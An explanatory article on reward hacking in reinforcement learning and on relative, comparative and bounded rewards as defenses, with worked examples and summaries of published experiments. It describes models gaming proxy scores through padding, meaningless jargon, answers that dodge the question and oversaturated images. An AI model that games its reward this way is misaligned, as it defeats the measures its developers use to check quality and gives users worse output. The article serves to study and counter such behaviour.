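# Relative and Comparative Rewards as a Defense Against Reward Hacking

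## Reward hacking and the kinds of relative reward

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model raises the score that training maximizes while the quality that score is meant to measure stalls or falls. It occurs in both language models and image generators. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer or a good picture, so developers train on a substitute, whose errors the model can learn to exploit. One family of defenses rewards an answer for how it compares with other answers, usually to the same prompt, regardless of the score it would get on its own. The proposals differ in what they compare an answer with and how much of the original score they keep.

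### Training on a proxy reward

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and so to every possible answer. Reinforcement learning treats this distribution over answers as the policy and adjusts it according to a reward, typically a single number that arrives after the last token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewards by source. Some come from a reward model, a network that has learned from human or AI preferences to score answers. Others come from a rule, such as a check that code passes its unit tests, or from a judge, a language model prompted to score or compare answers. Each is a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality people want.

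A training step begins when the policy samples one or more answers to a prompt. The reward source scores them. The training algorithm then turns the scores into advantages, signed weights that say how strongly to encourage or discourage each answer, and updates the network so that answers with a positive advantage become likelier and answers with a negative one rarer. In symbols, the update follows the sum, over the sampled answers y to a prompt x, of

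A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where A(y) is the advantage, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make y likelier. For image generators the "answer" is a picture and the details of sampling change, but the scheme is the same.

The raw score would be a poor weight. If all scores are positive, every sampled answer is pushed upward, and the useful information is in the small differences between pushes. Subtracting a baseline removes most of the noise. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that this subtraction also leaves the average update unchanged, as long as an answer's reward does not depend on the other answers in the sample.

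Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from the sample itself. The policy draws several answers to one prompt, the group, and answer i with reward rᵢ receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Four answers with rewards of 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.5 have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.94, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. The third answer's reward is exactly average, so it is neither reinforced nor discouraged. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation.

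Two other algorithms recur in the experiments. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come, computes advantages from the gap between prediction and outcome, and clips each update so that the policy changes only a little at a time. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, takes a fixed set of answer pairs and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference model. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

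Training usually includes a KL penalty. The policy then maximizes its expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting distribution. The divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate mainly on answers like those in its training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes how the policy's answers move further from that data as the policy changes, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

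### What hacking looks like and how to detect it

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, show two outputs from language models they trained with PPO on plain reward-model scores. One answers a request for slides on chip design in aerospace with a meaningless string of technical and celestial vocabulary. The other answers a question about how the price of a Caribbean trip compares with that of a trip to Las Vegas with a long description of beaches and resorts, but doesn't compare the prices. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on scores from HPSv2, a model of human taste in pictures, and the scores kept climbing while the colors became grossly oversaturated.

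The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) formally defines what cases of reward hacking have in common. Hacking occurs when optimizing a proxy shifts probability toward answers that score high on the proxy but worse on the true objective, which nobody observes. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to the survey, the most common case in text is exploiting writing style, especially length. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, reward models learn this correlation, and the policies trained on those rewards pad their answers.

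Definitions of overoptimization vary in strictness. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it as the regime where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward, but notes that performance can also merely plateau. Counting the plateau seems right for training runs, since a score that keeps rising while quality stays flat no longer measures quality. The paper also cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that, outside trivial cases, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders all policies exactly as the true reward does. No practical reward model meets that condition, so a defense can realistically aim only to let a flawed signal tolerate more optimization before quality declines.

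To see when optimizing a proxy reward stops helping, researchers plot it alongside a measure that is not used in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, replaced human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model so that this second measure would be exact. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels, then optimized against the proxies. As the KL divergence from the starting policy grew, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising.

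Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and studied how the safe amount of optimization depends on the preference data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Beyond K ≈ log M, extra optimization risks hacking with no promise of further gain. Because the limit grows only logarithmically with M, collecting more labels does little to solve the problem. Ten times as many comparisons extend the useful range by only about 2.3 units of KL divergence.

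Outside such artificial setups, the independent measure is a human rating, a benchmark, or a judge that compares the policy's answers with those of the starting model. Fu and colleagues use such a judge, and in their hacked runs the proxy reward rises as the win rate falls. Other reward models detect hacking less reliably. In the HPSv2 run, the score on a benchmark of how faithfully pictures follow the prompt fell from 61.30 to 58.77, but the scores from three learned quality models not used in training all rose slightly. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where other models did detect the problem. Optimizing only CLIP, a measure of the match between text and image, lowered the pictures' scores from two models of human preference. Whether a second scorer detects a hack presumably depends on whether it shares the flaw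 being exploited in the first.

### Scores learned from comparisons

Most reward models are relative in origin. Annotators rarely assign grades; they see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, and the training procedure has to recover scores from these choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that answer A beats answer B to

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

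Here r(x, A) is the score of A as an answer to prompt x, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point, and about 95% if it leads by three. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer).

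This formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt would change neither the predicted probabilities nor the training loss. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Comparisons within prompts therefore fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. The network will still output some level for every prompt, but the data don't determine that level. A poem that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer to a medical question that scores 2.

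The arbitrary constant cancels in the subtraction, which is the first reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove in a second lemma that the constant does not change which policy is optimal under the KL-penalized objective, so in principle maximizing absolute scores leads to the same policy. During training, however, the constant adds noise to updates that lack a good baseline, and it distorts any method that applies one fixed number to the raw scores of all prompts. A cap at five points, for instance, would constantly limit scores on one prompt and never on another.

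The reward has a separate constant for each prompt because people still usually compare answers to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory never required this, and argues that comparing answers to different prompts can even improve the quality of the labels. With enough such comparisons, rewards for different prompts would become comparable, leaving one constant for the whole model.

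### The comparative signals

Five ways of making the reward relative appear in the literature:

- Against a reference answer: the reward is the answer's score minus that of a reference answer, or the sigmoid of this difference, which by the Bradley–Terry formula is the probability of beating the reference.
- Against the group mean: the reward is the answer's score minus the average score of its group, as in GRPO, usually followed by division by the standard deviation.
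- Win rate: the reward is the share of comparisons that the answer wins against the other members of its group.
- Rank: the reward depends on the answer's place in an ordering of the group, which a judge can supply directly or which can come out of a tournament, as in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026).
- Transport target: with several reward models at once, the best trade-offs found for a prompt form a target set, and training moves weaker samples toward it along the cheapest overall matching, which a technique called optimal transport computes.

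The relative rewards in the list also differ in the inputs they are computed from. A reference or group-mean reward normally starts from pointwise rewards, which score each answer on its own, and then subtracts the reference score or the group mean. A win rate can be computed from the same scores, by counting how many group members an answer outscores, or from pairwise rewards, where a judge sees two answers side by side. An experiment that moves from pointwise scores to a pairwise judge changes both the form of the signal and the source of the information, so any improvement could come from either change or both.

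The claim to be tested is that such signals are harder to exploit than absolute scores, and its proponents give different reasons for it. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues argue that a win rate is "intrinsically robust to small biases" in the scores because it keeps only the order of the answers. Fu and colleagues are concerned that high scores stop tracking quality, so they use a bounded comparison with a reference, which gives extreme scores little extra reward. Ba and colleagues blame the use of one global target, because prompts differ in the highest reward that a good picture can reach, and pushing all of them toward the same number encourages shortcuts on some. Any one of these arguments could fail without the others failing. They also cannot apply equally to every signal on the list, because GRPO already makes a comparison when it subtracts a group mean, and the run that produced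 the oversaturated pictures used GRPO.

A fair test keeps the reward model fixed, changes only the form of the reward signal, and trains long enough for the absolute-score run to start reward hacking. It also needs an outside measure of quality. This is essential for within-group win rates because, if every comparison has one winner and one loser, the group's average win rate is always one half, whether the answers are getting better or worse. *Tournament-GRPO* therefore uses its training rewards only to check that the reward computation is working, and relies on separate evaluations to judge whether the model has improved.

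## What comparison removes from a reward and what it leaves

A reward model's score for an answer roughly combines the answer's real quality, an error, and an arbitrary constant that depends only on the prompt. Comparing answers to the same prompt cancels the constant. Reward hacking works through the error, because the policy can change its answers but not the prompt. How much of the error remains after a comparison depends on which features of the scores the comparative signal uses.

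### Four answers, one of them a hack

Suppose the policy samples four answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 9.0. The first three are honest attempts, and their scores rank them correctly. The last is a hack, a worthless answer whose score is almost all error.

Subtracting the group mean of 3.9 leaves −1.9, −1.7, −1.5 and +5.1. Adding ten points to all four scores would not change these differences, but doubling the scores would double them. Standardization also divides by the standard deviation, here 2.95, which removes the scale. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training agents that zoom into very large images, proves that GRPO's advantages stay the same if each group's rewards are multiplied by any positive number and shifted by any constant. The multiplier and the constant can differ between groups. For example, if the hack scored 3.0 instead of 9.0, the group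 would get the same advantages as the earlier example with rewards of 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.5.

Win rates and ranks keep only the order. Against the other three members of the group, the answers win none, one third, two thirds and all of their comparisons. These win rates would be the same if the hack scored 2.5 or 900. Rank-based advantages work similarly. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, space them evenly from +2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst:

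A = 2 − 4 · (rank − 1) / (G − 1), where G is the number of answers in the group

They argue that a reward model trained on comparisons is more reliable about which answer is better than about how much better it is.

A different kind of signal compares each answer with a reference answer from outside the group. If the reference scores 2.2, the hack leads it by 6.8 points. Passing this lead through a sigmoid keeps the reward below 1, so raising the hack's score further adds almost nothing to the reward. The table compares all these signals on the same four answers.

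| Signal | Changes to the scores that have no effect | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 9.0 (hack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 9.0 |
| Score minus reference score | Adding a constant to all scores, including the reference's | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +6.8 |
| Sigmoid of that difference | The same | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.999 |
| Score minus group mean | Adding a constant | −1.9 | −1.7 | −1.5 | +5.1 |
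| Standardized score | Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number | −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.51 | +1.73 |
| Standardized win rate | Any change that preserves the order | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| Evenly spaced rank | Any change that preserves the order | −2 | −0.67 | +0.67 | +2 |

Standardization already limits the hack's advantage to at most √3, about 1.73, in a group of four. The same ceiling limits how strongly GRPO can reinforce a rare success. But the hack also raises the group's mean, which leaves all three honest answers below it. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the honest answers in a group of size G have equal scores, each gets an advantage of −1/√(G − 1), or −0.58 in a group of four, however large the outlier is. Reducing the hack's advantage afterwards would not help the honest answers, because the hack has already raised their baseline.

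Ranking undoes part of this damage. The best honest answer's standardized score rises from −0.51 to +0.45, and the hack's share of the positive weight falls from 100% to 75%. But the hack still gets the largest positive weight, so it becomes more common in later samples. If two of the four answers carry the hack and tie at 9.0, and a tie counts as half a win, the standardized win rates are −1.41, −0.47, +0.94 and +0.94, which puts the best honest answer below average again.

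Ranking can also magnify small errors. Suppose padding raises the second answer's score by 0.3 points to 2.5, just above the better answer's 2.4. Its standardized score barely changes, from −0.58 to −0.51, but its standardized win rate jumps from −0.45 to +0.45. Wang and colleagues claim in *Pref-GRPO* that win rates are robust to small biases, but this holds only when the biases are smaller than the gaps between answers. Those gaps may be tiny when a group contains several answers of similar quality.

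The size of a lead can be worth keeping. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.2 points means a 55% chance of being preferred and a lead of 6.6 points means 99.9%, but a ranking counts each as a difference of one place. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) objects that rank-based rewards preserve the order of answers but weaken the information in the margins. If the answer that scored 9.0 were truly excellent, ranking would limit its reward for no benefit.

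One cannot tell from the scores alone which case applies. Tian and colleagues prove that any distribution of observed scores could come from either an honest process or a hacked one. Their method therefore scores each answer a second time, in another format or with another evaluator, and gives less weight to answers whose two scores disagree.

### When every answer carries the hack

If all four answers contain the hack and score 9.0, every difference from the mean is zero, every win rate is one half and all the ranks are tied. Standardization would divide zero by zero, so implementations treat this case separately. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026), for instance, sets all advantages to zero when the group's standard deviation is 0.00001 or less. The prompt then contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty, so the comparison neither reinforces the hack nor removes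 it. Sampling an honest answer by chance would not help either, because it would score below the hacks and training would make it rarer.

Exact ties are presumably uncommon with a neural reward model. If the scores are 9.00, 9.00, 9.00 and 9.01, subtracting the mean gives the top answer an advantage of only 0.0075. Dividing by the standard deviation raises that to +1.73, the same advantage the hack got among honest answers, but here it goes to the most extreme version of the hack.

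The same magnification can distort an accurate reward. *ViRA* considers a group of twelve correct answers in which one receives a small deduction for an extra zoom. However small the deduction, that answer's advantage is −3.32. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1, so GRPO penalizes an unnecessary zoom more than a mistake. *ViRA* avoids this by dividing by one scale for the whole batch, so that a small deduction has only a small effect.

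The hacked group still stands out when compared with a fixed reference answer. Each answer scores 6.8 points above the reference, or 0.999 after the sigmoid, so a developer can see that the policy has moved far from where it started. But the lead has the wrong sign for training, because the reward model scores the hack higher than the reference. GRPO also removes the lead, because the four rewards are equal and subtracting their mean gives zero again.

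### Best-of-n: selection by order alone

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of a reward model's scores. A fixed policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is the output. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the output unchanged, so the method would be safe if hacking depended on inflated magnitudes.

The same principle can be used in training. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a policy to imitate best-of-n. Its objective depends on an answer's reward only through the answer's win rate against the starting policy, which is the probability that the answer outscores a random sample from that policy.

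Best-of-n can nevertheless make answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the gold score under best-of-n by the formula

R = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted constants. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

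The decline follows from where the winners come from. Let Q(u) be the average real quality of answers that outscore a fraction u of the policy's samples. The expected quality of the best-of-n winner is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, the factor n · uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1. At n = 64, almost half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, so a flaw confined to that 1% can determine the result.

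For example, suppose real quality equals u for 99% of answers, but the top 1% are worthless hacks. A single random answer has an expected quality of 0.49. Best-of-n raises this to 0.81 at n = 10 but lowers it to 0.36 at n = 100, which is worse than choosing at random. The reward model orders nearly all pairs correctly, and no rescaling of its scores would change these figures.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) includes a theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", about the shape of this curve. According to the theorem, real quality can follow four patterns as n grows: it only rises, only falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Only a rise followed by a fall meets the paper's definition of hacking, so the theorem's title overstates the result.

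The theorem is also too strong, because it is stated for any bounded measure of real quality. Suppose quality is 0 in the lower half of the proxy ranking, 1 from the median to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Expected quality, V(n), is then 0.49 at n = 1, 0.93 at n = 6, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000, so the curve changes direction twice. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a correct version, in which V(n) changes direction no more often than Q(u), the real quality at proxy rank u. If real quality never falls as the proxy rank rises, best-of-n never gets worse as n grows. If real quality has a single peak, V(n) has at most one.

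In their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with small proxies of 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some versions they added random noise to a quarter of the labels. Each proxy ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell as n grew. In others the proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, and it was best not to select at all. The researchers propose calibrating n, or the strength of a softer selection rule, on a sample of answers whose real quality is known. This avoids the decline but requires the measurement that the proxy was meant to replace.

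Gui and colleagues tested 13 larger reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 candidate answers per prompt. In only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task was the top eighth of the ranking less accurate than the average candidate, and all six involved writing code. With one model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, any selection reduced accuracy, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at n = 32.

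Selecting by order alone therefore worked in most of these tests, although 32 candidates provide little evidence about the extreme top of a ranking. Reinforcement learning can also go beyond the starting policy's samples and make rare answers common. More preference data improves the order itself, but slowly, as the logarithmic limit of Aouad and colleagues implies.

### Heavy tails and bounded rewards

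Reward magnitudes create a separate risk when a policy is trained to maximize its average reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as real quality plus an error. They find that whether a KL penalty can keep the error from dominating depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Power laws are an example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

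Suppose the probability that an answer from the starting policy scores above t is 1/t³. A new policy could behave as before 99.5% of the time and choose among answers that score above 1,000 the other 0.5%. This raises the average reward by at least 5 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.07. If the policy instead chooses answers that score above one million 0.0005% of the time, the reward rises by at least as much and the divergence falls to about 0.00014. By going further into the tail, the policy can get the same gain in reward with almost no KL divergence. Its real quality barely changes, because nearly all its answers are the same as before.

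The trick fails with a light tail. If the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t), both versions require a divergence of about 5. Kwa and colleagues prove the heavy-tailed result in general. They also prove that with light tails, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's real quality grow without limit, provided that the error is independent of quality and quality has no upper limit.

Bounding the reward blocks this kind of exploitation. If every answer's reward lies between 0 and 1, moving 0.5% of the probability to extreme answers can raise the average by at most 0.005. More generally, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2), so a policy that barely changes can gain only a little. The bound has to apply to each answer. Kwa and colleagues show that limiting only the policy's average reward does not prevent the exploitation.

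An order-preserving bound, however, does not change which answers rank highest. Kwa and colleagues also analyze a policy that accepts only answers above a score threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavy tail, the average quality of the accepted answers returns to that of the starting policy as the threshold rises. Passing all the scores through a sigmoid changes the threshold's value but leaves the same answers above it.

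Gui and colleagues find that best-of-n depends on the tails of the error distribution in the same way when real quality is bounded and errors are independent of it. With normally distributed errors, quality keeps improving as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to the average quality of a random answer. If the worst answers have the noisiest scores, best-of-n can do worse than random selection even with normal errors. In one simulation with such noise, the quality of best-of-n answers declined although the scores had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

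Existing reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from the larger model. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. Yet overoptimization still occurs in practice. The researchers suspect that this is because errors are not independent of quality, so the features that inflate a score also make the answer worse, and bounding the reward does not remove that link.

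Bounding has a drawback if extreme rewards are real. For example, Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

Standardization can also undo most of the effect of bounding a reward. In the four-answer example, the sigmoid rewards are 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.999. GRPO would turn them into advantages of −0.80, −0.57, −0.34 and +1.71, so the hack's advantage is almost as large as the +1.73 it had without the sigmoid. If all four answers are hacks, scoring 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 9.0, the sigmoid shrinks the top answer's lead to 0.002, but dividing by the standard deviation restores its advantage to +1.73.

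## Rewards measured against a reference answer

The simplest comparative reward is an answer's score minus the score of a reference answer. The reference usually comes from the policy's starting point, a supervised model trained to imitate good answers but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Three published methods start from this subtraction and differ in how they use the result.

### Three formulas

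Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, use the difference as it is. Before training, the supervised model writes k answers to every prompt and the reward model scores them. During PPO, an answer y to prompt x then earns

contrastive reward = r(x, y) − (1/k) · Σⱼ r(x, y_ref,j)

The subtracted average depends only on the prompt, so by the second lemma of Rafailov and colleagues, subtracting it cannot change which policy is optimal, though it may make learning smoother. Shen and colleagues argue that it also penalizes prompts where the reward model is unreliable. For rewards of 0 or 1, they show that the expected contrastive reward contains the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁, where c₀ is the rate at which the reward model accepts bad answers and c₁ the rate at which it rejects good ones. But the average raw reward is 1 − c₁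 for good answers and c₀ for bad ones, so the gap between them is already 1 − c₀ − c₁ without any reference.

Their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model favor the contrastive reward. GPT-4 compared answers from the contrastive-reward model with those from plain PPO on about 100 prompts per task, and human annotators helped where its verdicts were tied or inconsistent. The contrastive-reward model's wins exceeded its losses by 17.7 percentage points for harmlessness and 28.0 for summaries. With one reference per prompt instead of five, the margin for summaries was only 3.0 points. Each margin has a standard error of roughly 7 to 9 points at this sample size, so the effect of extra references is uncertain.

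The experiment also changed the strength of the reward, because Shen and colleagues multiplied the contrastive reward by a running factor that makes its average match the raw reward's. If raw scores average 4 and the references average 3, the factor is 4, and a one-point difference between two answers counts as four points while the KL penalty stays the same. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger reward. The researchers also chose the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts and compared finished models, which measures quality but not how long training can continue before hacking begins.

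Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, bend the difference with a logarithm and a sigmoid:

log-sigmoid reward = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The formula follows from a definition of success. An answer is good if people would prefer it to the reference, which has probability σ(r − r_ref) under the Bradley–Terry model. The ideal policy gives the same distribution of answers as sampling from the starting model and keeping only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies each answer's original probability by its chance of being good, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Optimal training with a KL penalty of strength β instead multiplies the original probability by exp(reward/β) before rescaling. With β = 1, this produces the ideal policy if the reward is the logarithm of the chance of being good, log σ(r − r_ref).

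For example, suppose two answers beat the reference with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%. Training on raw scores with β = 1 multiplies the odds of producing the second answer rather than the first by ten. With the log-sigmoid reward, the factor is only 1.01, which seems closer to the difference a reader would notice.

The sum of several log-sigmoid rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference on every property scored, provided the judgments are independent. Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness and another harmlessness. An answer with a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property scores higher than one with chances of 45% and 99%, because its probability of winning on both is 0.81 rather than about 0.45. Adding the raw leads over the reference instead would give the two answers the same score.

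Fu and colleagues call their version Preference as Reward (PAR). It drops the logarithm and averages over M references, ten by default:

PAR = (1/M) · Σₘ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref,m))

The reward is thus the average probability, according to the reward model, that the answer beats a reference. The three formulas differ in how much the reward rises when an answer's score rises slightly. The table gives this gain per point of score, for a single reference.

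| Lead over the reference | Chance of beating it | Contrastive | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 95% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6.8 | 99.9% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The two sigmoid-based rewards flatten equally fast when an answer scores far above the reference. When an answer scores far below it, the log-sigmoid reward still gives a strong incentive to improve, but PAR gives almost none. The log-sigmoid reward is always below 0 and has no lower bound, while PAR stays between 0 and 1.

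The reference score determines where the curve flattens. Wang and colleagues recommend a good but achievable score, by default the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the prompt. They estimate this percentile with two small predictors trained on the scores of 64 answers per prompt. For harmlessness, they use a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference.

### PAR against other rewards under PPO

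Fu and colleagues compared these ideas on the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma2-2B, using about 33,000 training examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated answers. Their reward model picked the better answer in about 70% of test pairs. They trained each policy with PPO for one pass through the training prompts. DeepSeek-V3 then judged each policy's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts against those of the supervised starting model. The win rates below are statistically corrected for answer length, and 50% would mean no improvement over the starting model.

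| Reward | Reference answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | No | 0.1% |
| Score standardized by the running mean and deviation | No | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to one deviation around the running mean | No | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid | Yes | 47.56% |
| Score from an average of five reward models | No | 60.67% |
| Min-max: lowest score mapped to 0, highest to 1 | No | 66.98% |
| PAR | Yes | 70.81% |

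Three of the policies lost nearly every comparison with the model they started from. This degradation goes far beyond padding or a change of style, and it makes the differences look larger than they would at an earlier checkpoint. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is keeping the policy good for longer, so a developer does not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

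Two methods in the table also did fairly well without a reference answer, so a method does not need one to succeed for one epoch. The researchers then trained with the three best methods for a second epoch. The win rates of min-max and the averaged reward models fell, while PAR's stayed comparatively high and stable.

### Which ingredient matters

Running standardization fails because it subtracts the same running mean from every prompt's score and divides by the same running standard deviation, so the reward still rises linearly with the score, however extreme the score becomes. Clipping limits the reward, but as the policy learns a hack, the running mean rises with the scores, and so do the scores at which clipping begins. Shen and colleagues had a different problem with the running standard deviation, which kept growing during training, so dividing by it steadily shrank the rewards and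 slowed learning.

Bounding the reward is not enough either. Fu and colleagues tried the sigmoid of the raw score, σ(r), and it performed much worse than PAR with a single reference, because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. If two answers score 5 and 6, their uncentered rewards are 0.993 and 0.998, almost the same. Subtracting a reference score of 5 first makes the rewards 0.50 and 0.73. Centering on a reference in this way shifts each prompt's scores to the steep part of the sigmoid. The uncentered sigmoid would work well on a prompt whose scores were already near zero.

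Wang and colleagues found the same pattern for the log-sigmoid reward. Subtracting the reference and applying the log-sigmoid together improved performance, but subtracting the reference alone left it unchanged, and applying the log-sigmoid alone made it worse than with the raw reward. A rough reference seems good enough, since Fu and colleagues saw similar training curves with one to ten references.

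The strength of the KL penalty complicates the comparison in the table. Min-max rescaling is also linear as long as the lowest and highest scores do not change. If they are ten points apart, each one-point gain is worth 0.1, which makes the KL penalty ten times as strong relative to the reward. PAR's slope never exceeds 0.25, so the same penalty coefficient is at least four times as strong under PAR as under raw scores. A developer could get the part of the benefit that comes from a stronger penalty by raising the coefficient.

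The experiments by Wang and colleagues largely avoid this problem. They trained a small PaLM 2 model at many penalty strengths and compared policies with the same KL divergence from the starting model. Policies trained on the log-sigmoid reward did better at every divergence, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the training reward and may share some of its flaws, so the matching result from the PaLM 2 judge is important. At matched divergence, the log-sigmoid policies also produced fewer extremely high and extremely low scores. They relied less on two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. The curve's shape therefore has an effect of its own, at least for this method.

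Fu and colleagues nevertheless found that the log-sigmoid reward did much worse than PAR. They conclude that a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly, then flatten gradually. The log-sigmoid reward has no lower bound, which could explain the gap. But it also used a higher reference, the 85th percentile, so it flattened later, and its slope is larger, which makes the KL penalty relatively weaker. A single comparison can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

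Part of PAR's advantage comes from steadier training of PPO's critic. Fu and colleagues prove that under PAR the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.999, this limit is one million, which is too loose to explain the steadier training. But PAR lies between 0 and 1 and is given only once, at the last token, so its own contribution to the variance is at most 1/4.

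Their runs on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, show that unstable training is a separate problem from reward hacking. When they trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 on raw scores, reward hacking appeared from roughly step 1,500 to step 2,500, as the proxy reward rose while the win rate fell. Soon afterwards the proxy reward collapsed too, and the win rate dropped to zero. This was a breakdown of training, because the policy no longer succeeded even at the proxy. PAR prevented both failures in this run, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar contrast. With Qwen3-4B-Base neither failure occurred, and PAR brought no clear benefit. PAR also helps less under GRPO, which has no critic.

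### How far a bounded reward can be trusted

PAR is a predicted probability of winning, so Fu and colleagues checked it against actual wins, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The predicted probability tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8. Above that, the relationship weakened, and higher predictions no longer reliably indicated better answers.

A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points. At that lead, the PAR reward still increases by 0.16 per extra point of score, nearly two thirds of its maximum rate. The policy therefore still has an incentive to push into the unreliable range, and the incentive fades only gradually. Such a reward should delay hacking, and Fu and colleagues describe the result of the second epoch as a delay. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) observed a delay directly in *Echo-N1*, a report on training a companion chatbot. With the same scorer, hacking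 set in after about 4,000 samples when they used a reference answer, compared with 3,000 when they did not.

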